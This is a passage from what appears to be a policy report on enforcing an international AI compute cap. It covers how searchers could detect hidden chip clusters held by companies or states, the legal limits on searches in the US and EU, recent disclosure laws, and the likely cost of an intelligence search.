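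A project of 500,000 H100-equivalents would draw 86 MW, at 0.17 kilowatts each, and the median project would draw 260 MW. Searchers would have a good chance of noticing either project if it were at a single site. To keep every site below 10 MW, China would have to divide the smaller project among at least nine sites and the median one among at least 26.

Larsen writes that many members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects while writing the scenario, and that they remain substantially uncertain. The open questions include whether governments could soon do something to make such projects much less viable, and whether anyone can reliably prevent the theft of a finished model's weights. A project that started with a stolen model could skip much of the training, so searchers who looked only for a large training run might underestimate it.

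The detection estimates are less precise than the diversion estimate. In the same discussion, the AI Futures Project says that searchers would very likely find a secret project of 500,000 H100-equivalents even without new technology, though it is less sure of this than of detection with new tools. It expects that by 2040, reliable lie detectors and methods that check AI work without revealing its content will make it nearly certain that no secret project exists. Much of that confidence depends on the lie detectors, which a member of the team gave about a two-in-three chance of being invented if AI development paused at the level of top human experts.

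### Where the experts disagree

Published judgements about detecting hidden clusters range from near confidence to serious doubt, but many concern different situations, and cluster size explains part of the disagreement. In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues consider data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents hard to hide, and think intelligence services could probably locate sites with around 10,000. They expect searchers to find large sites within days or weeks. For smaller ones, they would rely on domestic authorities, who could use their legal powers and interview technicians who know how to build data centres.

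This judgement assumes that the domestic authorities want to find the cluster. It holds for a company that hides 2,000 chips from its government. It is much less reliable for a government with 100,000 chips at 20 sites, a case where Scher and Thiergart doubt that searchers could find the data centres at all. The two MIRI documents are compatible, because one gives ratings for single sites by size and the other is about a state that splits its chips between sites.

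Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from forbidden work, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. For each task, they look for the cluster size below which a method stops working. They conclude that as clusters shrink, finding hidden chips becomes impractical first. Inspectors can watch a monitored chip however small the forbidden run is, and they can track a new chip from the factory, but a small hidden site looks like any other building.

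Koopmanschap and Barten's argument also implies that the search does not have to continue indefinitely. If inspectors track every new chip, hidden clusters can contain only chips that existed when the treaty began, and inspectors have to find those only once. This depends on the assumption that no secret factory can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is true today, but they expect secret factories to become feasible if the computing power needed for a violation falls far enough.

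The initial stock of chips is a serious problem in itself. In the data Koopmanschap and Barten use, smaller companies and unidentified owners outside China held about 3.4 million H100-equivalents, enough to fill 116 of the larger clusters. Most of these chips are presumably in ordinary commercial use.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* takes a more optimistic view of verification as a whole. It proposes six largely independent layers, so that a violator would have to defeat all of them:

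| Layers | Where they work |
|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | On chips that have the features and still respond |
| Two kinds of monitoring device, for network traffic and for physical signals such as power use | At sites that inspectors can enter |
| Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence gathering | Anywhere that people know about the violation |

The independence of the layers is less reassuring for an undeclared cluster. Nobody has installed monitoring devices there, and the built-in features help only if the hidden chips have them. The remaining three layers all become weaker if a small and loyal group runs the project. The six layers could therefore be very reliable against cheating at declared sites but much less reliable against a hidden cluster.

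*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats satellite and aerial images, news reports and social media only as supplementary evidence. It also suggests borrowing design information verification from nuclear inspectors, who compare a facility with its plans. At a declared data centre, this comparison could reveal a hidden room full of undeclared chips. Images and power records can miss such a room because a large declared site has an innocent explanation for the cooling and electricity it uses.

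According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, a 2025 report by Harack and colleagues at Oxford relies on a broader mix of methods to find hidden sites, including satellite and aerial imagery, power monitoring, whistleblower protection, and human intelligence with interviews. Imagery and power monitoring depend on the site's size, while the other methods depend on what people know and are willing to tell, so the two groups should often fail in different cases. That advantage shrinks if the cluster is both small and run by a state. Two of the eight proposals in the comparison include no method for finding hidden clusters.

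Some readers of AI 2040 trust espionage more. One commenter in the AI Futures Project's discussion puts the chance that spies would uncover a secret project above 70%. That estimate is for a world that has already dismantled its advanced chip factories, where the great powers would fear AI so much that they would probably bomb any project they found. The commenter doubts that the United States or China would attempt one. Another participant replies that a state that considers AI very dangerous might still be tempted to cheat, because it could agree to a lower cap and gain power by secretly exceeding it.

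Even with a 70% chance of discovery, a search that finds nothing leaves considerable doubt. If searchers initially think a secret project is 50% likely and their spies find nothing, there is still a 23% chance that one exists. The 70% estimate also depends on how hard the great powers look, and the commenter cites no record of past searches to support it.

How certain detection must be depends on what else the treaty allows. A member of the AI Futures Project argues in the same discussion that a secret project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, because the participating countries would keep running far larger declared clusters. Under a complete halt, the same project might eventually produce the most capable AI in the world. Failing to detect it would therefore be much more dangerous under a halt, even if the detection methods were identical.

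### From suspicion to proof

A 45% chance that a site is an undeclared cluster justifies a visit, but hardly sanctions or a military strike. A government can reasonably act on suspicion when a mistake would do little harm, but it needs much stronger evidence when a mistake could start a war, as the false alarm over Iraq's weapons did. Verifiers could therefore set a low threshold for asking questions, a higher one for demanding entry and the highest for declaring a violation.

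Other states also have to accept the evidence. Images and power records can show them a large data centre, but the accused government can say that the centre runs weather forecasts. The strongest proof would be undeclared chips in the building, with serial numbers that inspectors from several countries have read. The next best would be a credible informant with documents that others can check.

The AI Futures Project's interval of 0.1% to 1.4% covers diversion that leaves no unambiguous evidence, which is a strict standard of proof. The United States might suspect much of that diversion but be unable to prove it, and China could keep the chips while the two governments argued. If the standard were reasonable suspicion, China could presumably divert less unnoticed, but there would be more false accusations.

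Refusing an inspection is also evidence of a violation, though not proof. Suppose a violator would refuse entry 90% of the time and an innocent government 10% of the time, perhaps to protect military secrets. A refusal would then multiply the odds of a violation by nine. For a site that both tests had flagged, the probability would rise from 45% to 88%. For a site with only one flag, it would rise from 0.9% to 7.5%, so most refusals at such sites would still come from innocent governments.

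### Detection before the run ends

A search can be reliable in the long run and still come too late. Suppose it has an 81% chance of finding a cluster within a year, with the same chance of discovery at every moment. The probability of finding it within t days is then:

1 − 0.19^(t / 365)

For a 100-day training run, this gives a 37% probability of detection. If inspectors need 30 days to enter the building after they first suspect it, they have to find it in the first 70 days, and the probability falls to 27%.

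Preparation gives searchers more time. If they detected clusters at the same rate during construction as during the run, two years of construction would give them a 98% chance of finding a cluster before the run ended. The chance would be 58% if the owner needed only three months to equip an existing building. Signs that can appear before the first computation, such as power connections, large orders and missing chips, therefore matter more than their ratings alone suggest.

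A secret project that needs many years is much easier to catch before it finishes. The Chinese project in the scenario takes 14 years, so even a 10% chance of discovery each year would give a 77% chance of discovery overall. One commenter in the AI Futures Project's discussion expects detection to become more likely as such a project ages, because staff and leaders change, someone may have a change of heart, and intelligence services keep accumulating evidence. Another points out that most GPUs may fail after about five years of use. If so, a project that lasted until 2044 would have to replace all its chips at least twice, and each replacement would give searchers another chance to notice chips being bought or diverted.

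## Information needed about companies and other private owners

A company that hides a cluster from its government still needs electricity, chips and usually a building. Suppliers and officials keep records of these, and the government, unlike foreign searchers, can order them to hand the records over. The government can also require companies to declare their chips and compare the declarations with suppliers' records. A violator would not declare its chips, but if other owners declare honestly, any large purchase or power connection missing from the declarations needs an explanation.

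### Who holds the records

The table covers five kinds of record in the United States. The last two columns give estimates of how many innocent parties a search would cover for two sizes of cluster. The larger has 29,000 H100s, enough for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP. The smaller has just over 16, because MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone hold up to 16 undeclared.

| Record | Who holds it | Already collected? | Search for 29,000 chips | Search for 16 chips |
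|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity connections | Utilities, grid operators | Yes, for billing; a few states want reports | At most 7,400 customers | At most 13 million customers |
| Chip sales and resales | Chip designers, server makers, dealers | Sellers keep invoices; no register of resales | At most 200 owners worldwide, besides the five largest | At most 360,000 owners worldwide |
| Cloud customers | Cloud companies | Yes, for billing; no general duty to report | Probably dozens | Probably many thousands |
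| Building permits | About 39,000 counties, cities and townships | Yes, but scattered | More than 4,000 data centres | Up to 5.9 million commercial buildings |
| Customs entries | Customs service | Yes | Probably dozens of importers | Up to 200,000 importers |

The electricity figures are upper limits. US customers other than households draw about 280 gigawatts on average, so the number that could each draw as much as a given cluster is at most:

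customers = total demand / demand of the cluster

For the 38 MW cluster this gives 7,400. The true number is much lower, because most of the demand comes from smaller customers. The limits for chip owners follow from the same reasoning, applied to the 29% of the world's AI computing power held outside the five largest owners at the end of 2025. The figures for cloud customers and large importers are guesses based on cost. At $2.50 per chip-hour, renting 29,000 H100s for 100 days costs about $174 million, which few customers can pay, while renting 16 for the same period costs $96,000.

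Even under a high cap, a cautious government might have to look at more customers than the table shows. If the violator used newer chips and trained for 300 days, the cluster would draw 4.6 MW, and up to 61,000 customers draw that much. If it instead split the H100s among 20 sites of 1.9 MW each, up to 147,000 customers would draw as much as one site.

Records of chip sales are the most specific of these, but they become less complete with each resale. A chip designer knows who bought chips from it but may not know who owns them after two resales. A government would therefore need a report of each resale. It would also need to total each buyer's purchases across sellers, because a buyer could build a large cluster from many modest orders.

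Wasil and colleagues propose that banks flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, as they already report suspicious transactions to the US Treasury. One such report in the early 2010s led investigators to an international bribery scheme and more than $100 million in criminal proceeds. But US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year, so a single useful report is a poor measure of how well the system works.

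Customs entries list the importer and the value of the goods, but tariff codes group AI servers with ordinary computers, and the importer is often not the final user. Building permits identify the site but not always the owner. Companies have used secrecy agreements, shell companies and code names when building AI data centres, according to Tom's Guide's *States are starting to ban the secrecy behind AI data centers* (2026).

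Cloud records matter because a customer could combine chips rented from several companies, or because the cloud company itself may own undeclared chips. In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that US cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers, and compared this with the "know your customer" duties of other industries. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the proposal as not enacted (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, 2024). The proposal also left out domestic customers, whom a cap would have to cover.

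### From large sites to small offices

Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, most electricity customers a search would cover are factories, hospitals, data centres and other large organisations. They have lawyers, already deal with inspectors and can usually show what they use their electricity for. A government could rule out many of them using public information and visit the rest.

A limit of 16 H100-equivalents would bring in other kinds of owners. Princeton University announced a cluster of 300 H100s for its researchers in 2024, slightly more than a 100-day run of 10^24 FLOP requires. Start-ups, hospitals and engineering firms own smaller groups of chips for work unrelated to frontier AI. They would all have to move their chips to a monitored facility or open their premises to inspectors.

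Sixteen H100s could also run in a home. They draw about 21 kilowatts, which is some 17 times the average for a US household but only half of what a common 200-amp home connection can deliver. With chips six years newer than the H100, the same computing power would need only 2.7 kilowatts, about as much as an electric oven. Electricity records would then be almost useless for finding these chips unless the government examined household consumption in detail, and even then most of what it found would be ovens, heat pumps and electric cars.

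*Verifying International Agreements on AI* avoids most of this problem by considering only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, which leaves smaller ones without oversight. The MIRI draft can't do the same, because it aims to stop training runs that need only a few hundred chips. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would create "some pathways for authoritarian risk" and could leak sensitive information. They think the risk of authoritarian rule is greater without a treaty, because governments may gain far more powerful AI for surveillance. Readers who doubt that governments would gain such AI have less reason to accept the intrusion.

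### What US law allows

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches. Courts decide which kinds of observation count as a search, and they have been fairly permissive about observing industrial sites but strict about observing homes.

In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), Dow had refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency inspect a 2,000-acre plant in Michigan, so the agency hired a commercial photographer to fly over it. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that this was not a search and needed no warrant, although enlargements of the photographs could show very fine detail. The majority added that using equipment not generally available to the public, "such as satellite technology", might require a warrant. Anyone can now buy sharp satellite images, which weakens that reservation. A government could probably photograph a suspected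 data centre from the air or from orbit without a warrant.

In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held, again by five to four, that federal agents had conducted a search when they pointed a thermal camera at a house in Oregon. They had concluded from its warm roof and wall that someone was growing cannabis under lamps. The rule covers devices that the public does not generally use and that reveal details of a home that investigators could otherwise learn only by entering it. The majority distinguished Dow's plant because an industrial complex lacks the special protection of a home. Thermal flights over a 38 MW site are therefore probably lawful without a warrant, but scanning a street of houses for a few dozen chips is not. The law is less certain for a small office or a university laboratory.

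Electricity meters raise a similar issue. A residents' group sued the city of Naperville, Illinois, which owns its electric utility, after it replaced residents' meters with ones that recorded consumption every 15 minutes. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit federal appeals court held that collecting these readings from homes was a search, because they can reveal when people are home and what they do there. It found the search reasonable, since the city wanted to modernise its grid and was not looking for crimes. The judges warned that the result could change if the city took readings more often or made them easier for the police to obtain.

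Searchers under a low compute cap would want both changes. They would need at least two readings a second to identify training, which fifteen-minute readings can't do, and they would use the readings to catch violators. The ruling binds courts in only three states and concerns homes, so it would not prevent fast meters at large industrial connections.

Investigators can usually obtain business records, such as a company's invoices and utility bills, with a subpoena, which doesn't require the evidence needed for a search warrant. The Supreme Court decided in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that bank customers have no constitutional privacy interest in the records their bank keeps about them. In 2018 the Court made an exception for records of a mobile phone's location over a long period. The Naperville judges refused to apply the *Miller* rule to household meters because people have no realistic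 choice about having electricity.

Inspectors normally need a warrant to enter a building without the owner's consent, even for a routine inspection of a business. In the leading case, *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), an Idaho firm had turned away a workplace safety inspector. A neutral plan for choosing sites was enough to obtain a warrant, without evidence against that particular firm, and a judge could issue it without telling the owner. A plan to visit every site with an unexplained power connection above 10 MW would probably qualify, but a plan to visit every building that could hold 16 chips would exclude very few buildings.

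Courts waive the warrant requirement for a few closely regulated industries, such as gun dealing and mining, if the law limits when and how inspectors may enter. Congress could try to add AI data centres to this group, but courts might not accept that. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to include hotels and noted that it had recognised only four such industries. A treaty wouldn't remove the warrant requirement either. The US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention requires officials to obtain a warrant if an owner refuses an international inspection.

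### The European Union

European law distinguishes businesses from homes in a different way. Under the EU's competition rules, the European Commission can order an inspection of business premises without a judge's prior approval. It needs a court's authorisation to search a private home, and national law may also require authorisation if a company resists and the police have to help. The German railway company Deutsche Bahn challenged an inspection ordered without prior approval, and in 2015 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the system because judges can review an inspection afterwards.

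The company still won part of its case. The Commission had told its inspectors about a second suspicion that their inspection order did not cover, and they found documents about it. The court annulled the follow-up inspections that relied on those documents. A compute inspectorate under this rule could enter a company quickly, but it might be unable to use evidence of anything it had not been authorised to look for.

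The EU also collects more information from data centres than the US government does. Since 2024, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have had to report their energy and water use each year. The rule would cover the 38 MW cluster and each of the 20 smaller sites, but not 290 H100s in one room. Facilities used only for defence and civil protection are exempt, and the public sees only aggregated figures. An annual report would come too late to stop a 100-day run, unless someone compared it with current electricity records.

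### Disclosure laws since 2025

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed the closest thing the United States has had to a compute register (Federal Register, 2024). The rule, which never took effect, would have required quarterly reports from companies that trained advanced models or owned large clusters. Owners would have had to report each cluster's location and total computing power, along with their plans for the next six months. The department relied on the Defense Production Act, which allows the president to demand records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. It had already conducted a mandatory survey in January 2024 of companies it knew were developing such models.

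The cluster threshold was 10^20 operations a second (Akin Gump, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, 2024), which is about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, or half as many in 8-bit. The proposal would have spared nearly everyone from reporting, but it would also have exempted the cluster of 29,000 H100s in the worked example, which could complete a training run above 10^26 operations in 100 days. The developer would still have had to report the run itself.

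AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists the reporting rule as not finalised. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that in May the Commerce Department told its officials not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to most countries. The rule would have let cloud companies exceed the limits if they accepted strict security and reporting duties, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The department withdrew another planned rule on chip exports in March 2026. Freifeld (2026) quotes a former official who thought the withdrawal reflected disagreement within the administration.

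In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let the Commerce Department require licences when foreigners use controlled chips over the internet, a power the law did not clearly give it. The bill was still with a Senate committee in March, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Licences would give the government information about foreign customers, but not about an American company that trains on its own undeclared chips.

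States have been more active, mainly because residents worry about electricity prices, water and noise. North Dakota Legislative Council's *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (2026) counts more than 300 data-centre bills in over 30 states in the first six weeks of 2026. Several of the resulting laws would happen to help a search for hidden clusters:

| State | Requirement | Threshold | Would it apply to a 38 MW cluster? |
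|---|---|---|---|
| Nebraska | Annual report on energy and water use | Data centres | Yes |
| South Dakota | Separate electricity terms for data centres | 10 MW | Yes |
| Oklahoma | Notice to regulators, the county and neighbours within 60 days of buying land | 75 MW | No |
| Alabama | State review of electricity contracts | 150 MW | No |

The Nebraska reports go to a state department and a legislative committee, according to *NCEL Policy Options* (2026), a survey by the National Caucus of Environmental Legislators. The other thresholds reflect the cost of new power lines rather than the size of a dangerous training run. If a compute cap relied on such laws, a violator would face very different rules in different states.

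Other bills target secrecy agreements between developers and local officials. In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data centre had signed such an agreement, according to AI Now Institute's *Ban Nondisclosure Agreements (NDAs) in Economic Development*. Developers have reasons for secrecy unrelated to a compute cap. News From The States quotes a Republican politician saying that investment advisers want confidentiality agreements to keep their analysis from competitors. Tom's Hardware's *Many talks between data center developers and local governments are wrapped in secrecy* cites developers' concern about insider-trading rules.

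Business groups have resisted the bans with some success. Miller's *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (2026) found in August that lawmakers had introduced bans in more than a dozen states but only Delaware's had cleared a legislature. That bill passed the Delaware Senate 20 to 0 and the House 37 to 3 (LegiScan's *DE SB312* (2026)). It bars state and local agencies from signing agreements that hide information about data centres of 100 MW or more (Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 312* (2026)), so it would not cover the 38 MW cluster.

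New Jersey's Senate passed a broader bill in October. It also covers secrecy agreements with land sellers and would deny building approval to any applicant who signed one, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals* (2026). Proposals in Michigan and Ohio rely on fines of at most $1,000, which would be negligible compared with the price of a $900 million cluster.

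Florida delays disclosure instead of banning secrecy agreements. Sexton (2026) reports that the law signed in May still permits these agreements with state agencies, and development agreements become public after 12 months, according to the North Dakota survey. A new data centre takes 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, so neighbours would often learn of it before it operated. But a violator who equipped an existing building in three months could finish a 100-day training run nearly six months before the 12 months ended.

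These laws would help journalists, neighbours and independent researchers more than a government, which can subpoena a company despite a secrecy agreement. But investigators have to know whom to ask, and public files let many more people notice a site that doesn't fit its stated purpose.

### Objections and safeguards

Civil-liberties critics of such monitoring fear that records gathered to enforce a compute cap would soon be used for other purposes. Sacramento, California, provides a close precedent. Its public utility searched customers' smart-meter data for more than a decade and gave police, who were looking for cannabis, over 33,000 tips about homes with high electricity use. In November 2025 a county court ruled that the programme broke a state privacy law. Sixteen H100s would use about 15,000 kilowatt-hours a month, so a search for small clusters would also look for high electricity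 use in smart-meter data.

The other objection is to the monitoring agency itself. An agency that knew where every large group of chips was, who rented it and what it computed would hold trade secrets from across the AI industry. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that verification could centralise information and power and hinder innovation. The danger is greater if the agency can also switch chips off, because whoever controlled it could disable a rival's chips. Advocates of monitoring propose several safeguards.

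Collecting information only about clusters above a size threshold protects the most people while weakening enforcement the least, provided the cap is high. Under MIRI's limit, it offers little protection. Thresholds also tend to fall as software improves, and MIRI's technical body could lower them at short notice, so monitoring could spread to many more small owners without a new parliamentary vote. Requiring a vote before the threshold fell below a set level, such as 1,000 chips, would slow the treaty's response but leave that decision to elected politicians.

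**Purpose limits.** A law can forbid officials to use compute records for tax, immigration or ordinary criminal cases. The 2024 US proposal provided for confidentiality under the Defense Production Act, but the act lets the president disclose the information if withholding it would harm national defence. The Deutsche Bahn ruling is a stronger model, because the authority lost the benefit of its improper search. That remedy works when a case reaches court, but does little against an intelligence service that uses the records secretly and never has to present them in court.

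**Independent oversight.** Judges or an outside inspector could approve intrusive requests and audit the agency's searches. The US court that supervises intelligence surveillance approved all but 11 of almost 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. The court also made the government revise some applications, so the approval rate exaggerates its leniency. Still, a court that hears only one side in secret is a limited check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would make it harder for one government to abuse the system, though it could delay action against a real violation.

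**Automated screening.** Software could compare records where they are already stored and pass on only suspicious cases, so that officials never read the rest. This protects fewer people as the search widens. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of customers, it would send officials the records of at most 74 innocent customers in a search for the 38 MW cluster, but up to 130,000 in a search for 16 chips. Someone would also have to match power, purchase and permit records held by different organisations, and a system that can do this to find chips can do it for other purposes. Screening doesn't avoid the constitutional problem with homes either, because the Naperville court treated collecting the readings as a search in itself.

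If the cap covers only clusters of tens of thousands of chips, these safeguards could plausibly keep the intrusion close to what large companies already accept from tax, safety and environmental inspectors. If it also covers clusters of a few dozen chips, limiting the intrusion would depend on purpose limits and oversight working for years across millions of records, and neither has been reliable enough in the past to justify confidence that it would.

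## Intelligence needed about states

A government hiding a cluster controls the utilities, customs officers and police whose records would expose a company doing the same, and it can imprison anyone who talks. Foreign searchers therefore have to watch from outside or secretly obtain copies of the records.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls methods unilateral if they work without the observed state's cooperation. According to the paper, such methods can reveal a state's activities in broad terms, such as its investment in chips and power supply, but can't reliably show what its computers are doing. The broad information may be enough to identify a violation in the case of an undeclared cluster, because having the cluster is already prohibited.

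### What outsiders can collect

The intervals below are judgements based on how fast a violator could act. An owner could equip an existing building in about three months and finish a training run 100 days later.

| Method | What to watch | How often | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Candidate buildings, power lines, cooling equipment | Every one to three months | As long as the cap lasts |
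| Signals interception | Officials, builders and suppliers who might be involved | Continuously | As long as the cap lasts |
| Cyber intrusion | Databases of grid operators, customs offices and contractors | A new copy once or twice a year | Until the access fails |
| Recruited sources | People who plan, build, run or pay for computing sites | A few contacts a year | Years, including recruitment |
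| Allied intelligence | Equipment makers' sales and service records, partners' intercepts | Whenever partners share | As long as the alliance holds |

Nuclear inspectors work to similar deadlines. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of roughly one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, according to its report on Iran (IAEA, 2025).

Signals interception is more likely to expose the people around a cluster than the training itself. Traffic between sites is encrypted and may never leave the country, but a builder still has to order equipment and discuss delays. An agency might have to monitor several hundred people and firms continuously, because it can't recover a call it didn't record.

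Cyber intrusion could produce much more information at once, such as a grid operator's list of every connection above 10 MW. Searchers could cross off the sites they can explain and concentrate on the rest. But a government could leave a secret site off the list, and an intruder can lose access at any time. Computers at a military site may also have no outside network connection.

*Espionage in Our AI Future*, by the former CIA officer Thomas Mulligan, lists information on such isolated computers among the things that only human sources can obtain. Gaining a source's trust may take years, so an agency has to start recruiting before it suspects a violation. Mulligan also thinks that intelligence officers know too little about AI to recognise valuable information, and wants all of them to receive basic training in it. He notes that many people in AI are uneasy about their work, which might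 make some of them willing to talk. A treaty could strengthen that motive, since a source would be exposing a breach of rules that their own government had accepted.

Allies can provide intelligence that one country can't collect alone. Companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply much of the AI chips, memory and chipmaking equipment, and their governments can ask them about unusual orders. But shared reports can create false confidence if two agencies unknowingly rely on the same informant.

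States with weak intelligence services would depend on states with stronger ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a third country could trust the United States to check China, and China to check the United States, because each would want to catch the other cheating. This rivalry is a better safeguard against missed violations than against false accusations, because each may also benefit from accusing the other falsely.

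*China's Cognitive AI Research*, an older study from Georgetown University's CSET, concluded that the United States and its allies lacked the means to gather detailed enough information on Chinese AI, and called for sustained monitoring. Private analysts have since done some of this monitoring using open sources. For example, Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) maps AI data centres in China and examines the organisations behind them. Such a map could help searchers account for known sites, but it would probably omit a secret one.

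### How much work a search would take

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the intelligence effort that a compute cap would require. A rough estimate has to start with the number of sites. Outside households, China used about 8,400 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 950 gigawatts on average. A cluster of 29,000 H100s needs 38 MW, so at most 25,000 customers could each draw enough power to run one. The true number is much smaller, so 5,000 candidate sites is plausible for a cap of 10^26 FLOP. For a cap of 10^24 FLOP, 100,000 sites would be a cautious minimum.

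The estimate assumes that:

- analysts get a new image of every candidate site four times a year and spend two hours on each;
- 5% of sites need a follow-up each year, which takes one analyst 30 working days;
- a tenth of those follow-ups lead to a full investigation, with interception, hacking and human sources, which occupies ten people for a year;
- another 100 people track chips, purchases and specialists;
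- every one of these people needs one more for translation, technical support and management.

A working year has 240 days, each person costs $300,000 a year, and an image covers 25 square kilometres at $15 each.

| | Cap of 10^26 FLOP | Cap of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate sites | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| New images a day | 55 | 1,100 |
| Image analysts | 21 | 417 |
| Follow-ups a year | 250 | 5,000 |
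| Follow-up analysts | 31 | 625 |
| Full investigations a year | 25 | 500 |
| Investigators | 250 | 5,000 |
| All staff, with support | 800 | 12,300 |
| Yearly cost | $250 million | $3.8 billion |

Full investigations account for most of the cost, and the number of people each one needs is the least certain assumption. If each needed 20 people instead of ten, the cost of the search under the higher cap would rise from $250 million to $400 million. Taking images monthly would add only about $40 million and would give searchers three chances to notice a building that its owner equips in three months.

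The United States could afford either search. Its national and military intelligence programmes together received $106.3 billion in the 2024 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The search would take 0.2% of that under the higher cap and 3.6% under the lower one. More recent figures are similar. The national programme received $73.3 billion for 2025, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025), and the military programme received $30.9 billion for 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026).

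US intelligence spending may soon rise sharply. ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) lists a request of $81.9 billion for 2027, and the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* lists a separate $50 billion request. The military request is about $19 billion above that programme's 2026 budget, and this increase alone would pay for the cheaper search more than 70 times.

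These totals don't show whether the agencies have spare capacity. The government publishes no breakdown, so outsiders don't know how much is spent on satellites or on China. The estimate also leaves out the cost of satellites and listening stations, because it assumes existing ones could do the work alongside their other tasks. Staffing and access are limits too, since few people know both Chinese and data-centre engineering, and a larger budget does not guarantee a source in the right building.

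The IAEA is much smaller. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 190 states. Its regular budget for nuclear verification has been around €160 million a year, or about €53,000 per activity, including laboratories, cameras and administration. But its inspectors mostly visit places that states have declared. To find secret ones, they also rely on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains. National intelligence budgets cover the cost of producing those tips, so the IAEA's spending greatly understates the total cost of nuclear verification.

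### Military data centres

Armed forces and intelligence agencies have their own data centres, and a state may refuse to admit inspectors whatever the sites contain. From outside, a legal military data centre can look much like one that violates the cap. It may have guards, underground halls and its own generators, and its owner won't answer questions.

Harack and colleagues assume that such institutions will use AI for secret work and that future treaties might have to cover even this work. They describe a tradeoff between transparency and security, because evidence that would prove a state's compliance could also help its enemies. They advise designing agreements to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would leave fewer places where an inspector's request threatened unrelated secrets.

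A treaty could also give each state a small allowance of chips for closed military sites. Inspectors would count the chips at the gate but would not see what they were used for. An allowance of 20,000 H100s would be too generous, since that many could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 145 days. With 5,000, the same run would take 580 days. The allowance would not stop a state from adding chips that inspectors had not counted, so it would work only with a reliable chip register.

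The Chemical Weapons Convention offers another model, called managed access. A state that receives a challenge inspection may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers, but it must still let inspectors investigate the suspected violation. At a data centre, inspectors could count servers without seeing what ran on them. Managed access has had little testing under pressure, because no member state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

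China's new military complex shows how little a suspicious site may reveal. Grey Dynamics' *China's Military Ambition Seen in World's Largest Command Center* describes a 1,500-acre building site, ten times the size of the Pentagon, about 20 miles southwest of Beijing. Military experts expect it to replace an older command centre in the Western Hills.

*Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* suggests that the complex might also hide a data centre for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, argues that a command centre would justify heavy security. He also points to signs of underground construction, room to expand, and a nearby lake that could cool the computers and partly mask their heat. But he says there is "no public evidence" of large-scale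 AI computing there, and describes his review as preliminary and non-specialist.

Webster's arguments show that the Chinese complex could house a cluster, but they would all be equally true if it were only a command centre. Its size is almost no evidence of a cluster, because 29,000 H100s need about 0.1% of the area. Webster also compares the complex with a Meta campus in Louisiana that he puts at 92 acres, but that figure matches the floor space Meta announced. The Louisiana site covers about 2,250 acres, which is more than the Chinese complex. He thinks a secret project would prefer one huge campus because distance slows training, but Nvidia kept 96% of its single-site training speed when it split the work between sites 1,000 kilometres apart.

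Webster rightly adds that a government with a secret programme would try to conceal the evidence. But this means that finding nothing hardly weakens the suspicion, and China could not easily disprove it without opening its command centre. Analysts could still look for features a headquarters would not need, such as a power supply of hundreds of megawatts or very large cooling pipes to the lake. Until they find one, the complex belongs among the 5,000 candidate sites and gives no grounds for an accusation.

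### Theft, targeting and secrecy

A hacker who enters a cluster's network to count its chips may also be able to copy any model stored there, and the observed state can't know which the intruder wanted. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that states can already steal AI secrets easily by hacking, bribing staff or tampering with hardware. An earlier AI Frontiers article said that protecting models from foreign adversaries would take unprecedented security. If so, spying to enforce a treaty might add little to the secrets already being lost, but a state with a valuable secret model would probably still treat the intrusion as an attack.

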